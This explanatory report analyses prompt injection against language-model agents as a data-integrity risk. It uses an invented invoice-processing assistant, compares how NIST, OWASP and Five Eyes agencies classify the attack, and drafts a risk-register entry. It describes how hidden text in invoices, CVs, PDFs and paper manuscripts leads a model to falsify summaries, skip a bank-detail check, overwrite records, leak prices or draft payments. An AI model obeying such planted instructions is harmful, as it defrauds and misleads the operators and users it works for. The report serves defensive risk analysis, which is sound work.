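# Prompt injection as a data-integrity risk: classifying it, tracing its consequences and judging the controls

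## What prompt injection is and what data integrity means

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (a program that reads text and continues it). An attacker gets text into the model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction, which neither the system's operator nor its user intended. When the model only answers questions, the damage is a wrong or unwanted answer. Many companies now connect models to mailboxes, document stores and accounting software, where the same attack can alter a record or move money.

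Some enterprise risk frameworks classify prompt injection as a data-integrity risk. Data integrity means that data is accurate and complete, and that only authorized people change it. The classification is plausible because the attack arrives as data and often leaves damaged data behind. How well it fits depends on how a model's input is assembled and on the definition of integrity, which accountants and security engineers use somewhat differently.

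### An assistant that reads invoices

The accounts department of an invented company runs an AI assistant. The assistant reads 10,000 supplier invoices a month, matches them to purchase orders, updates supplier records when details change, and drafts payments. One month, an invoice contains an embedded instruction meant for the assistant, not the accounts staff.

The assistant is an agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that opens an attachment or edits a supplier's address. Every invoice, including the 9,999 honest ones, is untrusted input because someone outside the company's control wrote it or could have altered it. The label describes where the text came from, whatever the sender intended.

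### How the model's input comes together

Before the model can handle an invoice, ordinary software has to assemble its input. The operator's instructions, which developers call the system prompt, usually come first. Here they would include the matching rules and a rule that any change of bank details needs a check. The clerk's request follows, perhaps to process the morning's inbox. The software then searches a retrieval store, a collection of documents such as contracts and past orders, and adds whatever looks relevant. When the model calls the tool that opens an invoice, the software adds the invoice's text to the input as a tool result.

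All of this ends up as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model handles text. Call them $x_1$ to $x_n$. The model computes

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

which is the probability of each possible next token given everything so far. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats. The formula has no term for who wrote token number 4,000. A rule from the finance director and a line from a stranger's PDF go in as the same kind of thing.

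An agent repeats this cycle many times. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides it into six steps. The agent receives its prompts, retrieves documents, reasons about a plan, generates a tool call, runs the call, and adds the result to its context before the next round. Retrieval and reasoning are optional. Conventional programs keep separate interfaces for separate inputs, while an agent holds everything in one context. So the text of an invoice that the assistant opened in the first round will normally still be in its context in the fifth, when the assistant drafts the payment.

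The contents of that context deserve very different amounts of trust. Wang and colleagues class the operator's and user's prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted. They class retrieved documents as partially trusted because most, but not all, researchers assume that nobody has tampered with them.

Developers do mark the parts. In chat models they use special tokens, reserved vocabulary entries that show where the user's turn or the model's own turn begins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these tokens as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that different model families use entirely different token sequences for the same role. Companies also train models to rank the sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "Chain of Command", which gives each instruction an authority level so that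 the model can resolve conflicts between instructions.

But a marker is just more tokens in the sequence, and a ranking is only a learned tendency. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that nothing cryptographic separates instructions from data, and that the model resolves conflicts between them with learned heuristics. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, because the model is an "inherently confusable deputy". This means a program with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing.

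*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models keep instructions and data apart. The test inserts an unrelated instruction into either a task or its data and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it is in the task and ignores it when it is in the data. None of the models separated the two reliably, and neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) solved the problem, according to the summary of these results in *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025). Part of the reason may be that models infer where text came from more by how it sounds than by its label, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found.

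Standard model designs lack a boundary between instructions and data, but researchers are trying alternatives. A standard model represents each token by one fixed vector of numbers, whether the token belongs to an instruction or to a document. In *ASIDE*, Zverev and colleagues rotate that vector whenever the token is data, so the same word has a different representation in each role from the first layer onward. Across models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, the average attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injections in text, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The design also needs the application to know in advance which text is data, which would be easy for invoices and harder for a general chatbot.

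In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a London trade conference (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Direct and indirect injection

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, followed instructions in the text it was supposed to translate instead of translating it. The name was an analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which the contents of a web form run as a database command. Developers were building services by joining a user's text to a pre-written prompt, much as careless programmers had once inserted user text into database queries.

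Databases can prevent injection because the program can send the command and the values separately, and the database never executes a value. Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on current architectures. Attacks had already worked on a GPT-3 model that took the instruction and the input as separate parameters.

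Goodside's examples show direct injection, in which the attacker is the user who supplies the text. At the invented company, that would have to be a dishonest clerk. In indirect injection, a third party plants the text in content that the system reads, so the attacker needs no access to the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) set out the indirect form and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Text on a web page that a human visitor couldn't see was enough to influence the assistant when it read the page. The paper also described delivery by email, which is how the invoice with the embedded instruction reaches the accounts department.

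Who is harmed depends partly on who the attacker is. A direct attacker usually wants something that the operator means to withhold. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that indirect injection often harms the system's own user. The clerk who asked the assistant to process the inbox did nothing wrong, but the transaction may well be recorded under the clerk's name.

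Some definitions of prompt injection are narrower. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the term only for instructions in external content, which excludes direct prompt injection. The same post reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Such attacks are hard for an accounts department to recognize, because many honest suppliers also send polite notes about changed payment details.

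People also confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. *SoK* (2026), a study that maps the forms prompt injection takes, defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, which is that untrusted text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. By these definitions, coaxing forbidden content out of a model that has no operator's instructions is a jailbreak but not an injection. An invoice that makes the assistant ignore the company's matching rules is an injection, even though a content moderator would not object to anything in the output.

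### Two meanings of integrity

Security engineers classify harm to information by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means that only people and programs with permission can change it, and only in permitted ways. Availability means that those with permission can use it when they need to.

Auditors also use the term "data integrity", mostly to mean that records are correct. The ledger is complete, the amounts match what the company owes, and the account number listed for each supplier belongs to that supplier. How an error got in matters for fixing it, but the record is wrong whether the cause was a typing mistake or fraud.

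The two meanings usually go together, which is why a single definition can cover both, but data can meet one without meeting the other. If a clerk who is authorised to edit supplier records mistypes a bank account number, the record is wrong even though nobody has made an unauthorised change. An intruder who breaks into the system and corrects a postcode makes the record more accurate, but the change is still a serious security incident.

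Prompt injection makes this harder because the assistant needs permission to edit supplier records to do its job. If the embedded instruction leads it to replace a supplier's bank details, the access log shows an approved program making an approved type of change, and a control that checks only which user account made the edit won't flag it. Nobody at the company wanted the change, but to count it as unauthorised, the company has to check where the instruction came from as well as which program carried it out. Most business software doesn't record the instruction's origin, although some newer designs attach labels to data that follow it from its source to the action it influences.

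Machine-learning researchers have broadened the engineers' meaning of integrity further. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack that forces an AI system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker. A misleading answer on a screen qualifies, even if no stored record changes. Their definition excludes inaccuracy that arises without an attacker, so an assistant that misreads a smudged total fails the auditor's test but falls outside their taxonomy. They adapt the other two properties so that availability covers timely access to the system's outputs and privacy covers restricted information that the system holds or can reach. They also add misuse, where the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

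Wang and colleagues use this wide meaning of integrity in classifying 37 papers on prompt injection attacks, collected up to October 2025. Of these, 30 targeted integrity, four confidentiality and two availability. The count gives only limited support for treating prompt injection as a data-integrity risk, because the 30 consist mainly of hijacked goals and hijacked actions, many of which would leave every record in a company's database unchanged. It also reflects what researchers chose to attack, which could differ a lot from what companies lose. The categories overlap too, since the confidentiality attacks increasingly work by hijacking the agent first and having it send the data out.

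### What the one invoice could do

Depending on what the embedded instruction asks for, and on what the assistant's tools allow, the invoice could have any of five consequences:

- The assistant gives the clerk a false summary, reporting that the invoice matches its purchase order when it doesn't.
- The assistant skips the bank-detail check that the operator's instructions require.
- The assistant corrupts a supplier record by overwriting the real account number.
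- The assistant leaks the prices that other suppliers charge, for instance in a reply to the sender.
- The assistant drafts an unauthorised payment, which goes out with the rest of the batch.

Only the corrupted supplier record fails both tests of integrity, because the account number is wrong and nobody with authority wanted it changed. The summary is false, but the invoice and order behind it are unchanged. When the assistant skips the check, the company loses a safeguard without knowing it, though the data may still be correct. If the ledger correctly records when the payment was made and which account received it, the ledger is accurate, and the only problem is who ordered the payment. Leaking the prices breaches confidentiality but leaves every figure in the company's price files correct.

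## Placing prompt injection in a risk register

A risk register lists each risk an organisation faces, along with its owner, its rating and the controls that apply. Most registers also record the class of risk, which can affect who owns it. If the invented company enters prompt injection under data integrity rather than cyber security, the entry will probably go to the person who looks after supplier records, instead of someone with a different budget who may be unfamiliar with purchase orders.

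### Where the main frameworks file it

There is no agreed risk class for prompt injection, and NIST alone has classified it in two ways. In NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list each attack under every property that an attacker can violate with it, so prompt injection appears under four headings. NIST's earlier profile of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, classes it under information security. That profile also includes a risk named "information integrity", but this covers misleading content and disinformation, so the shared word "integrity" does not help to classify prompt injection.

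*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tactics found in 191 reported cases. It divides attacks on AI systems into those on "model integrity" and "data integrity", and puts prompt injection under model integrity. In 2024, Australia's cyber security agency labelled prompt injection "input manipulation", a term it also used for adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause a model to make mistakes). In May 2026, the agency and its counterparts in the other "Five Eyes" countries (the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand) issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which sorts the security risks of agents into five categories. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) gives prompt injection its own entry in its ranked list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications.

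| Framework | What it sorts | Where prompt injection goes |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2, March 2025) | Attacks, by the property they violate | Availability, integrity, privacy and misuse; indirect injection under availability, integrity and privacy only |
| NIST AI 600-1 (July 2024) | Risks that generative AI creates or makes worse | Information security |
| Marchal and colleagues (2024) | Tactics, by the part of the system they target | Model integrity |
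| Australian guidance (2024) | Threats to organisations that use AI | Input manipulation |
| ASD's ACSC and partners (May 2026) | Security risks of agents | Behaviour risks, and also a weakness that agents inherit from language models |
| OWASP GenAI Security Project (August 2026) | Risks to applications built on language models, by rank | Its own category, in first place |

Most of the disagreement comes from the middle column. People who sort by target put prompt injection under the model, because the attacker manipulates the model, while people who sort by damage have to list it several times. The two views of the attack are compatible, but they produce different headings in a register, and these can mislead a reader who doesn't know how the risks were sorted.

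Marchal and colleagues define "data integrity" attacks as those that alter a model's training data or compromise that data's security and privacy. This includes poisoning (corrupting the training data), exposing private information in it, and stealing it. Their "model integrity" category covers attacks on the model itself, its settings or its input prompts. It includes prompt injection, adversarial inputs, jailbreaking, repurposing a model against its maker's intentions, stealing a model's design, and steganography (hiding messages in a model's output). Neither category covers a company's own records, such as a supplier ledger. The scheme also treats stolen training data as an integrity problem even though the thief changes nothing in it, which neither an auditor nor a security engineer would accept. *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data* (Iyer, 2024),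 a secondary account, adds to the confusion by placing steganography and model theft under data integrity, while the original table appears to keep them under model integrity.

NIST's term "misuse" is also easy to misread. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for getting round the owner's restrictions on what a system may produce, and they don't list indirect injection under it. An outsider who gets the invoice assistant to draft a payment has misused it in the everyday sense, but under their definitions this is an integrity violation, because the assistant is working against its intended objectives. A risk manager who copies the four NIST headings into a register should copy the definitions too.

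The joint guidance on agents comes closest to describing how an incident unfolds. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the five categories as privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural and accountability risks. It puts prompt injection under behaviour, with jailbreaks and data poisoning, but a single fraudulent invoice at the invented company would involve all five. The assistant can edit any supplier's bank details, though on most days it only needs to read them (privilege). It both opens documents from strangers and drafts payments (design). It follows the embedded instruction (behaviour). The false account number then reaches every system that uses the supplier file (structural), and afterwards nobody can tell from the log why the record changed (accountability). If the company files the risk under behaviour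 alone, it will probably concentrate on the model's behaviour, which it can control least.

A company can work around the lack of agreement by recording OWASP's identifier, LLM01:2026, and looking up the equivalents in other frameworks when an auditor asks. SC Media reports that OWASP mapped its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including both of MITRE's catalogues of attack techniques. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's review, the mappings are in one appendix that cites fixed versions of each framework, including NIST AI 600-1. The company still has to assign someone to own the risk.

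### The case for data integrity

The embedded instruction reaches the assistant inside an invoice, and accounts departments are used to checking invoices they can't trust. They ask who sent the document, whether it matches an order, and who approved any resulting change. Some of these checks apply directly to prompt injection. Provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from, would show that the request to change a bank account came from an outsider's PDF, which the company's access log doesn't show. Change control requires a documented reason and a second person's approval before anyone alters an important record. It would stop the false account number whether the request came from a tricked assistant, a dishonest clerk or a forged letter.

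Classifying prompt injection as a data-integrity risk also gives it an existing owner. Somebody at the company already answers for the supplier file, has staff who reconcile it, and reports to a committee that reads the results. A new category called "AI risk" may have none of these for a year or more. COSO, the body behind the internal-control framework that many US companies use for financial reporting, issued guidance on generative AI in February 2026. The framework itself already calls for information that is accurate, complete and protected. A finance department that follows it has approval limits, audit trails and auditors who test them, so those tests could cover an entry under data integrity at the next audit.

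Damage from an injection can also last, as bad data does. Invicti notes that an instruction written into an agent's persistent memory or a retrieval store affects every later session that reads from it. The company would have to find and correct the contaminated entry, then trace what had depended on it, much as it would after discovering a wrong price in its master file. People who manage data know how to do this, but incident responders who are used to closing a session or blocking a sender may stop too early.

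Perhaps the best argument is that integrity controls are useful even if nobody ever attacks. OWASP compared a vote of its members with recorded incidents, and misinformation, meaning false or unsupported model output that people or systems rely on, ranked near the top of the incidents but near the bottom of the vote. If the company has ordinary software re-match a sample of invoices to purchase orders, the software will catch a false summary whether an attacker caused it or the model misread a smudged total. A finance director who doubts that anyone would target the company can still justify paying for that control.

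### What the label leaves out

Reconciliation compares one record with another, so it can't catch a leak, which changes no record. The owner of the supplier file would have little reason to pay for checks on outgoing messages, and might not know that the assistant can send them. This is a serious gap. OWASP ranks sensitive information disclosure second, and found that practitioners' opinions and the incident record largely agreed about that risk.

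Unauthorised payments can go unnoticed in the same way. The ledger entry is accurate, so an auditor who checks only its accuracy will not discover that nobody at the company wanted the payment.

Data-quality checks can also miss the injection itself, because they test whether data is true, and an instruction is neither true nor false. An invoice that carries one may have the right total, the right order number and a valid tax number, so it would pass every check of its contents. It may even come from a real supplier whose mailbox somebody else has taken over. The danger is that the assistant may act on the instruction, and the person who owns the supplier file usually can't change what the assistant is able to do.

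David C, who describes the model as a confusable deputy, would start here instead. Security engineers have long known of "confused deputy" flaws in ordinary programs, and they can usually fix them by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls a language model "inherently" confusable because no such fix is available for it. A risk assessment should therefore treat the impact of an injection as the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model controls. For the invoice assistant, the company should write down the worst that a stranger could do if they were able to edit supplier records, read price files, send email and draft payments.

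The test is harsh but useful because it doesn't require guessing what an attacker might write. It applies to leaks and payments as well as altered records. In David C's example, a recruitment system scores CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in one to approve the application. The system makes the wrong decision, but the CV remains exactly as the candidate wrote it, so a search for corrupted records would find nothing.

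But the deputy model also misses some consequences. An assistant with no tools can still tell a clerk that an invoice matches its order when it doesn't, leading the clerk to approve a bad invoice. The test rates the impact as zero, because an attacker with "direct access" to an empty set of tools could do nothing. Comparing the assistant's summary with the original documents, which is an integrity control, would catch the error. The deputy argument therefore seems right about the cause but incomplete about the consequences, and the data-integrity view has roughly the opposite problem. A register can use both if it records the cause separately from the consequences.

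### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

People who run risk registers are used to closing entries. With SQL injection, for example, a tester finds the flaw, a developer applies the standard fix, the tester retests, and someone marks the entry as resolved. If prompt injection is the same kind of flaw, its entry should be handled the same way.

David C argues that this expectation is dangerous because a language model doesn't distinguish instructions from data as a database engine does. The engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. The developer's fix, a parameterised query, keeps the command and the values apart. This removes the problem because it enforces a distinction the engine already makes. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction to enforce. Detecting suspicious text, marking sections as data and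 training the model to prefer its operator's instructions all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. These measures can make attacks harder, but they can't remove the problem as parameterised queries do for a database.

A manager misled by the analogy may therefore buy a filtering product, record the risk as fixed and leave the assistant's permissions alone. David C tells risk owners that no product or appliance can remove the risk entirely, so they should expect some residual risk after controls are in place and be wary of vendors who claim to stop the attack. If a system can't tolerate that residual risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

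David C fears that as companies build generative AI into most of their software, prompt injection will bring a wave of attacks like the one from SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and before most of them had adopted the fix. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. SQL injection is now rare because it had a complete fix that developers eventually made standard, but prompt injection has no equivalent fix.

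Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's Top 10 for language models, also changed his view. He told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that when the list began, prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection and mostly preventable with care. He now calls that assumption false and thinks attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them.

A boundary may still be possible. David C writes that the attack *may* never be fully preventable, and designs such as *ASIDE* build a distinction into the model, with partial success so far. If one of them worked as reliably as a parameterised query, the SQL comparison would be fair again. Until then, the register entry should have a review date and stay open.

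### How OWASP ranked the risk, and the missing incidents

OWASP published the 2026 edition of its list on 4 August, and prompt injection ranked first for the third edition running. Sensitive information disclosure came second, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. The other seven entries are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in document retrieval systems, and unsafe handling of model output.

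Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, according to ReversingLabs, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort. The vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders said they favoured the vote because the list is meant to express a consensus and one noisy year of data could otherwise overturn it.

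It's worth working out how much protection those weights give a risk that people fear but seldom record. Suppose that the vote $V$ and the incident record $D$ are both scores on the same scale. The combined score is then

$$S = 0.75V + 0.25D$$

and prompt injection ($P$) stays ahead of a rival ($R$) as long as

$$V_P - V_R > \frac{D_R - D_P}{3}$$

So its lead in the vote only has to exceed a third of its deficit in the incidents. A risk with a clear lead among practitioners can rank first with hardly any incidents.

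Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on the incident record alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". It concludes that the public count understates the risk.

The explanation is plausible, but a low count can't confirm it. The count would also be low if few attackers had tried, if companies had missed successful attacks, or if the incidents had been filed under another name. To tell these explanations apart, OWASP would need to know how many attempts defenders blocked, which public databases of successful exploits don't record.

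Other evidence gives the defence effect only modest support. Marchal and colleagues reviewed media reports from January 2023 to March 2024, when the attack had only recently been named and few companies can have had mature defences. If defences keep the count down, that period should have produced many incidents. The reports contained 11 cases of prompt injection, all of them research demonstrations or tests. The only two real-world compromises of AI systems used other tactics. The comparison isn't clean, because the data came from media reports and attackers had less to gain when far fewer models had access to tools.

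Data leaks are another awkward case for OWASP. Companies have spent heavily for decades to prevent them, yet sensitive information disclosure is still prominent in the incident record. Part of the reason may be that leaks need no attacker, since an employee can cause one by pasting the wrong file into a chatbot. Reporting rules may also contribute, because breach-notification laws force companies to report many leaks, while no law requires anyone to report that a model followed an injected instruction.

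Misfiling looks like the better-supported explanation, or at least a large part of it. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories (public notices of software flaws) that mentioned language-model components and were published on the code-sharing site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. They drew a random sample of 100 from the 260 that affected packages with a definite or possible connection to language models. Two people labelled each sampled advisory by hand with OWASP's 2025 categories, using more than one label where needed. Their agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

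Prompt injection applied to 18 of the 100 advisories, third behind supply chain risks (44) and excessive agency (20). These labels came from people who read the advisories closely and could choose several labels for each. OWASP's classifiers, by contrast, left prompt injection outside the top ten.

Shifat and colleagues' other findings suggest how prompt injection could go unrecorded. The standard fields of an advisory record the type of coding error, using a long-established catalogue called CWE, but have no place to note that a language model was involved. The researchers found no error types that were new to language models. One advisory, for a library called spacy-llm that adds language models to text-processing software, is labelled as code injection. That label is correct for the faulty code, but it leaves out the path through prompt templates and model output by which an attacker could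 reach the fault. In addition, 37 of the 100 advisories fitted several OWASP categories, often because a manipulated prompt, careless handling of the output and excessive permissions had combined. Someone who has to choose one category for such a case may well choose the permissions or the leak, since those are easier to see.

The study is a limited test of OWASP's claim. Advisories describe flaws that somebody found, often a researcher, and give little evidence of how often criminals exploit them. Supply chain risks probably dominate because GitHub's database exists to warn people about shared software packages. OWASP's corpus also included a database of AI harms, where the mix of cases could be very different. But part of that corpus came from vulnerability databases, which have the gap that Shifat and colleagues describe.

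If misfiling is the main reason, incident databases mostly record consequences, and prompt injection is a cause. Comparing its count with that for information disclosure therefore compares a cause with one of its possible effects. The first-place ranking is good evidence that practitioners take the attack seriously, but poor evidence of how often the invoice assistant will face one. The company shouldn't estimate likelihood from either the ranking or the low count.

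Excessive agency may be the more useful signal, as several commentators on the list say the vote and the incidents agree closely there. That fits the NCSC's argument, because excessive agency is another name for a deputy having more privileges than it needs. OWASP recommends assuming that someone will fool the model and limiting what it can then reach. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that this is right in principle, but he worries that companies will respond by adding too many approval steps. He argues that agents need considerable freedom to find and repair their own faults, and that removing it makes them less capable and less secure. This argument may have some merit for an agent that maintains software, but an assistant that matches invoices doesn't need to repair itself, so the company loses little by withholding that freedom.

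### A register entry for the invoice assistant

The invented company pays about £20 million a month on its 10,000 invoices, an average of £2,000 each. A clerk can release single payments of up to £25,000, and anything larger needs a second approver. The largest suppliers bill £300,000 a month. The company rates an impact below £10,000 as low, one up to £100,000 as medium and anything above that as high. These figures are invented, but a real company would have an equivalent for each.

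The top of the entry describes the cause, once:

- **Risk:** text in a supplier's document makes the invoice assistant follow instructions that nobody at the company gave.
- **Cause:** the assistant reads untrusted input while it holds permission to edit records, read prices, send email and draft payments.
- **Reference:** OWASP LLM01:2026.
- **Owner of the cause:** the head of finance systems, who can remove a tool from the assistant or switch it off.
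- **Status:** open, with a review every six months and whenever the assistant gains a new tool or source of documents.

Below it, each consequence has its own line:

| Consequence | What it damages | Impact | Owner | How the company would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False summary of an invoice | The clerk's decision; the documents stay correct | Medium: up to £25,000 on one approval | Accounts payable manager | Ordinary software re-matches a sample of invoices to orders |
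| Skipped bank-detail check | A safeguard; the data may still be correct | High: up to the £300,000 that the check protects | Financial controller | More changes of bank details than completed checks |
| Overwritten supplier record | Data integrity, in both the auditor's and the engineer's sense | High: £300,000 for each month before the supplier complains | Supplier data manager | A call to the supplier on a number already on file |
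| Leaked supplier prices | Confidentiality | Medium: weaker bargaining and possible breach of contract | Head of procurement | Review of messages that the assistant sends outside the company |
| Unauthorised payment | Authority to spend; the ledger may be accurate | Medium: up to £25,000 for each payment | Treasurer | Payments with no approved invoice behind them |

The overwritten record rates higher than the unauthorised payment, even though the payment is the more obvious theft. A bogus payment has to get past an approver who asks what it is for, and a second approver if it is above £25,000. A false account number in the supplier file diverts legitimate payments instead. The invoice is real, the amount matches the order and both approvers are right to sign, but the money goes to the wrong account every month until the supplier calls.

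The skipped check and the overwritten record are steps in the same fraud, so the company shouldn't add their figures together. They still need separate lines because different people can stop them. The financial controller can move the bank-detail check into software that runs regardless of what the assistant decides, and the supplier data manager can require a phone call before a new account number takes effect. The company gives the whole entry the highest of the five ratings, because averaging three medium consequences with two high ones would produce a rating below high.

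Leaked prices are the hardest to rate. The company can recover some misdirected payments and correct a record, but it can't take back a price list that a competitor has seen. Procurement might reasonably argue for a "high" rating if a few contracts account for most of its spending.

The table has no likelihood column yet. Likelihood depends partly on how often such an invoice arrives and the assistant follows it, which is common to all five lines, and partly on the permissions and checks that apply to each line. The company will need to test its own system to estimate either part. The joint guidance on agents recommends beginning with low-risk, clearly defined tasks, which here might mean only matching invoices and writing summaries. If the assistant couldn't edit records, open price files, send email or draft payments, the false summary would be the main consequence left to rate.

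## Manipulated outputs and bypassed safeguards

The invoice assistant can give a false summary or skip the bank-detail check in a single answer, without calling a tool. The damage spreads when a person or another program relies on that answer.

### How planted text changes an answer

Vassilev and colleagues list three things that researchers have made systems do through indirect injection. The systems summarised sources incorrectly, gave information that the attacker had specified, or hid certain sources from the user. David C's example of a recruitment system adds a changed score, which is the easiest to follow step by step:

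1. A candidate puts an instruction in a CV, in text that a person looking at the page won't notice.
2. The recruiter's software extracts all the text in the file and places it after its own request to score the CV.
3. The model produces a score. This is only a token or two, so the planted text works if it makes a high number likelier than the one the candidate's experience would have earned.
4. The model then writes its reasons. The score is by now part of its input, so the reasons will probably support it.
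5. The recruiter sees a good score with a plausible explanation, and invites the candidate to an interview.

A false summary comes about in the same way, except that the planted text has to influence a few sentences instead of one number.

An injected instruction can hide a source from the reader only if the assistant is drawing on several documents. Suppose a clerk asks whether a supplier's new price is reasonable, and the assistant retrieves the contract, last year's orders and the supplier's covering letter. Text in the letter leads the assistant to ignore the contract, which caps the price. The assistant then correctly reports that the new price is close to last year's. Checking each sentence of the answer would reveal no error, so the clerk could notice the problem only if they knew that the contract was among the documents.

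### Why the user may see nothing wrong

A PDF can contain text that doesn't show on the page. Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned other judges about this in 2025. Techdirt's *prompt injection* archive quotes his explanation that an AI assistant "reads the full text layer rather than only what appears to the eye". The assistant can therefore read a hidden instruction that the judge can't see.

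The text doesn't have to be invisible, though. People ask for a summary to avoid reading the original, and a clerk with hundreds of invoices to approve will rarely open one that the assistant has already matched. Vassilev and colleagues add that these attacks often change a model's behaviour in subtle ways. For example, a summary with one wrong figure looks like any other summary.

Models sometimes expose an attack by flagging the hidden text. In tests by lawyers that Techdirt describes, some models did this and others didn't. In Brazil, a court's AI system flagged hidden text in a filing, and the lawyers responsible were fined $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. Such a fine is a real deterrent to a lawyer whose name is on the filing, but it would be much less of one to a criminal who sends an invoice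 from a stolen mailbox.

### False statements and persuasive writing

An invoice can also mislead the assistant without containing any instruction. If a supplier delivers 100 boxes but bills for 120, and the assistant reports 120, it has read a dishonest invoice correctly. A rough way to tell this apart from prompt injection is to consider how a careful clerk would read the same invoice. The clerk would also report 120, but would find an injected instruction out of place.

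The two problems need different checks. Comparing the assistant's summary with the invoice catches an injected falsehood, because the two disagree. It can't catch an error in the figure of 120 boxes, because the summary and the invoice give the same number. To catch that, the company has to compare the invoice with something the supplier didn't write, such as the company's own delivery record.

Persuasive writing is harder to classify. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) tested whether rewording a scientific paper's abstract, without changing the science, improves the review an AI model gives the paper. The strongest version of the rewording succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original AI review had suggested rejection. On a 10-point scale, it raised the acceptance rating by 1.31 points with Gemini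 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

Both reviewers were models from their makers' cheaper lines, so the effect may be smaller on stronger models. Still, defences against injection cannot fully protect a scoring system, because an applicant could gain a point or so by writing for the model even if software removed every instruction from every document. Gal also found the rewording hard to distinguish from ordinary editing, so an organisation would struggle to ban it.

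### Hidden instructions to peer reviewers

The best-documented real attempts to manipulate outputs come from scientific publishing. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review each submitted paper, and some reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors were hiding instructions for these chatbots in their manuscripts.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for more and found 18 papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication. Ten contained only an instruction to review the paper favourably, three contained only an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three gave the model a detailed outline of which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the prompts were nearly identical, which suggests to Lin that authors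 copied them from one another.

The same searches on four other preprint sites found nothing, and Lin found no cases in published papers at that time. But 18 is a minimum, because Lin could find only papers that still contained the hidden text. Authors benefit from the text only while reviewers have the paper, and can delete it before posting a public version.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the text as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because an instruction that brings the author no benefit could also reveal that a reviewer used AI, yet all of these instructions favoured the author. Lin still calls the practice "questionable" instead of assuming fraud in every case, because some authors may have copied the text without much thought.

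It is unknown whether any of the 18 papers got a better review. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own tests, however, hidden instructions had no effect when the user had explicitly asked for a critical review. The effect therefore depends on the user's request, and planted text probably has more influence when that request is vague.

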